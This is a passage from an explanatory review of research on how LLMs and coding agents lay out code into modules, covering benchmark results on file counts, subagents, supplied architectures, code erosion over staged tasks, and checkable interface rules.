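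Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) separated the two effects in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*. They first defined a modularity score based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code (roughly one, plus one for each branch or loop). They assumed that an ideal function has a complexity of 5, so a program with a total complexity of 20 should have four functions. With two functions it scores 0.5, and with none it scores 0. The score is capped at 1.

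The researchers then compared four kinds of example:

- solutions with a high modularity score
- solutions to the same problems with no functions
- the solutions without functions, after GPT-3.5 Turbo had split them into functions
- those rewritten solutions, after human programmers had put the code of each function back where the program called it

The last two should differ only in modularity. The table shows how often generated programs were correct on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

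| Model | Modular | No functions | Rewritten with functions | Rewritten, functions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 5.3% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 6.8% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1% | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.4% |

Every model did worse with the modular solutions than with those without functions. Removing the functions from the rewritten examples helped some models and hurt one. On a second set of problems, APPS, the two smallest models did slightly better with the rewritten examples that kept their functions. But 66% to 78% of the gain from rewriting remained after the programmers removed the functions, so most of it came from something else that GPT-3.5 Turbo changed.

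Kang and colleagues conclude that modularity isn't a main cause of better code generation. They studied the examples given in a prompt, using old models and short competition programs. Their result doesn't show what layout a model chooses for a new program, or whether that layout makes the program easier to extend.

### How agents lay out new programs

In *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an empty folder and a description of a command-line tool, and let them decide how to organise the code. The 94 tools were based on real projects in Python, JavaScript and Go. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, built each tool in two harnesses. The median number of files per tool was between one and three for every model, while the human projects varied widely.

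The contrast is weaker for small tools. The 40 easiest projects average 1.62 files and the 21 medium ones average 2.33, so the big differences probably come from the 33 hardest, which average about 18,500 lines. Some runs also produced no valid files, which lowers the medians. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents use few files to avoid import errors and to keep the whole program in view, but they didn't test this.

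Newer models vary more in how many files they write. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from their documentation. They could run the original programs but couldn't see the code. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, usually wrote one file. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 13 to 25, with a median of 15. The harness doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Grok 4.6 wrote a similar number of files in Codex and in Claude Code.

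In their longest runs, Lyu and colleagues compared a single agent with a main agent that handed modules to subagents. The table shows the results for delta, a program that displays differences between versions of a file.

| Who wrote delta | Files | Share of lines in the largest file | Average complexity per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 1 | 100% | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 22 | 12% | 16.0 |
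| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 5 | 89% | 26.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | 27 | 12% at most | 14.9 |
| The original developers | 76 | 9% at most | 4.5 |

Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol divided its code into modules on two of the three programs in the long runs. On the third, delta, it kept most of the code in one file.

### Does the divided version work better?

On delta, the program written with subagents passed 84.0% of the hidden tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 75.2% for the single agent's program at the same cost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was 10.3 points.

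But subagents also start with an empty context window, which could explain the gap just as well. To test this, Lyu and colleagues gave the code that the single GPT-6.1 Sol agent had written after about eight hours to a series of new sessions with no history. For the same total cost, two such series reached 91.7% and 89.3%, compared with 90.1% for the program written with subagents and 82.5% for the agent that kept its history. The new sessions had inherited code that was mostly in one file, so that layout wasn't limiting the agent much. With GPT-5.6 Sol, new sessions didn't close the gap, so modularity remains a possible cause.

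Other results suggest the effect is small. On lightningcss, which processes web style sheets, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a single file when it worked alone, and its final score was within a point of the version written with subagents. Across 20 programs in shorter runs, the score gain from subagents had a correlation of only 0.10 with the number of extra files they produced.

The closest test of simply asking a model for modules also used delta. A single agent received the instructions written for the subagent runs, which include splitting the work into modules, but it couldn't start subagents. It averaged 57.6% after four hours, compared with 54.1% without the instructions and 67.9% with both instructions and subagents. The instructions also asked for speed and more testing, so the 3.5-point gain may not come from modularity.

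Dividing the work can also cause failures. In one extra test, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the interpreter for the Lua programming language. The main agent kept the core and left the nine standard libraries to subagents. Two of the libraries, for debugging and pausing functions, need access to the core's call stack, the record of which functions are currently running. No agent had the job of providing that access. The divided program passed 90.1% of the tests, compared with 94.5% for a program written by a single agent. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's program passed, 69 needed the call stack. The comparison used one run of each kind, and the single agent had four hours instead of two, but the missing access explains most of those failures.

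Separate files also don't protect a program from mistakes in code that everything passes through. While rebuilding a compiler called solar, the main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every import line in the language contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and missed the problem.

### Giving the agent a design

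An agent could also follow someone else's design. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a small task-management service. In three trials the agent received only the features, web addresses and data fields. In three others it also received a written description of the architecture, in which separate services exchange messages through a shared "event bus" and never call each other.

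Without the design, the agent still met every functional requirement. It provided all 25 web addresses and a working demonstration, and used about the same number of tokens. But it put all the data in one shared store and never built an event bus. A judge, also Sonnet 4.6, scored the code on a scale of 1 to 10.

| What the judge scored | Features only | With the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Following the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
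| Obeying the design rules | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Average | 5.08 | 8.42 |

Almost three quarters of the gap comes from the top two rows, where the agent lost points for breaking rules it had never seen. The gap in code quality is more informative, but it is based on three trials per condition and one judge's scores. When GPT-5 rescored 30 of the study's programs, its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with Sonnet's. Neither judge tested whether the code was easier to change, which Canedo leaves to future work.

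The format of the design mattered most for weak models. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided a third of the web addresses when the design was written as prose, but all of them when it was written as TypeScript interfaces, which list each service's functions with their inputs and outputs. Sonnet 4.6's average scores for five formats were within 0.17 points of each other.

Adding rules can lower performance. Canedo cites a study by Dente and colleagues in which extra architectural constraints lowered it by an average of 30 percentage points.

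### Extending code that an agent wrote earlier

The benefits of a good layout should show up when the program has to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems that grow in stages. One starts as a tool that searches Python files for text. The agent then has to add support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic fixes and finally support for three further languages. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests.

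The researchers measure how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions, which they call erosion. Each function has a mass, equal to its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 16 has a mass of 160, and ten nine-line functions, each with a complexity of 3, have a combined mass of 90. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 160/250, or 0.64.

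Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. On one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing one helper.

The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that the agents' code eroded about five times as fast, but they compare one stage of a problem with one commit by a human developer. A stage adds a whole feature, while a commit can be a tiny fix, so the difference in speed is hard to interpret.

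### Does the decline lower later pass rates?

The share of cases in which the code passed all the tests for its main features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per stage more than doubled. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no agent got through a whole problem without a failure. However, later stages can be harder in themselves. The strictest score also repeats all earlier tests, so on that score one mistake at the second stage can make every later stage fail.

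A better test is to make the code cleaner and see whether the pass rate rises. For this test, three models received a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, such as needless code and over-engineering.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Stages passing all tests, plain | Stages passing all tests, quality | Stages passing the new tests, plain | Stages passing the new tests, quality |
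|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 28.1% | 24.0% |

The quality prompt cut erosion by a third or more, but the code didn't pass more tests. If eroded code were the main reason for later failures, test results should have improved somewhat. But the evidence against a link isn't conclusive. The plain prompt's figures come from each model's best run, which favours that prompt wherever a model had more than one run. The quality prompt may also have taken effort away from getting the features right, which would hide any benefit of cleaner code. And the problems have only three to eight stages, while a real project goes through hundreds of changes.

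The result fits the SonarSource study, in which tidier code saved tokens without raising the pass rate. Here, though, the quality prompt raised the cost per stage for all three models.

### Interfaces that a program can check

Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025), in *The Modular Imperative*, argue that a module needs a clear boundary and that other code should use it only through its interface, so splitting code into files isn't enough. In their view, models write code that looks modular but doesn't follow this principle.

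In their small experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a single file of 586 lines when asked to build a mock blog dashboard. Given a specification that defined the modules, it wrote separate files with about four times as much code and no extra features. The files still depended on each other in hidden ways, and several held copies of the same data that someone would have to keep consistent by hand. When the model moved both versions to React, a library for building web pages, the single-file version worked at the first attempt, but the divided version had a bug that took five more prompts to fix. React has its own way of dividing a page into parts, which may have clashed with the existing modules.

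In another test, the model had to add a module that counts the tasks in a to-do list. In one of two runs, the new module read the task store's private variables directly instead of calling the functions meant for that purpose. The code worked, but a later change to how the store keeps its data would break the new module.

The paper proposes replacing vague advice with rules that a tool can check. "Avoid tight coupling" leaves the model to judge what counts as tight, but a simple program can search the code for violations of "Must not access anything in another module whose name starts with an underscore" and send them back to the model. In the `Money` example, a team could rename `cents` to `_cents` and reject any change that uses it outside `money.py`. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI similarly enforces its rules about which code may depend on which.

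With specifications written in the Rubric tool, Sonnet 4 edited only the right file and left the private variables alone. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the to-do app had about 100 lines, each test ran twice, the model is several generations old, and Graciolli works for Midspiral, the company behind Rubric. In the same experiments, adding "Only implement what is explicitly requested" to the prompt also kept one over-ambitious edit to a single file, at no extra cost.

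Checks of this kind can stop an agent from bypassing an interface, but they can't add one that the plan left out. In the Lua case, no rule about private variables would have helped, because the two libraries needed a way to reach the call stack and the plan didn't include one. A developer or the main agent has to work out what the modules need from each other before assigning them. A short test that calls the core from each library would then show early whether they work together.
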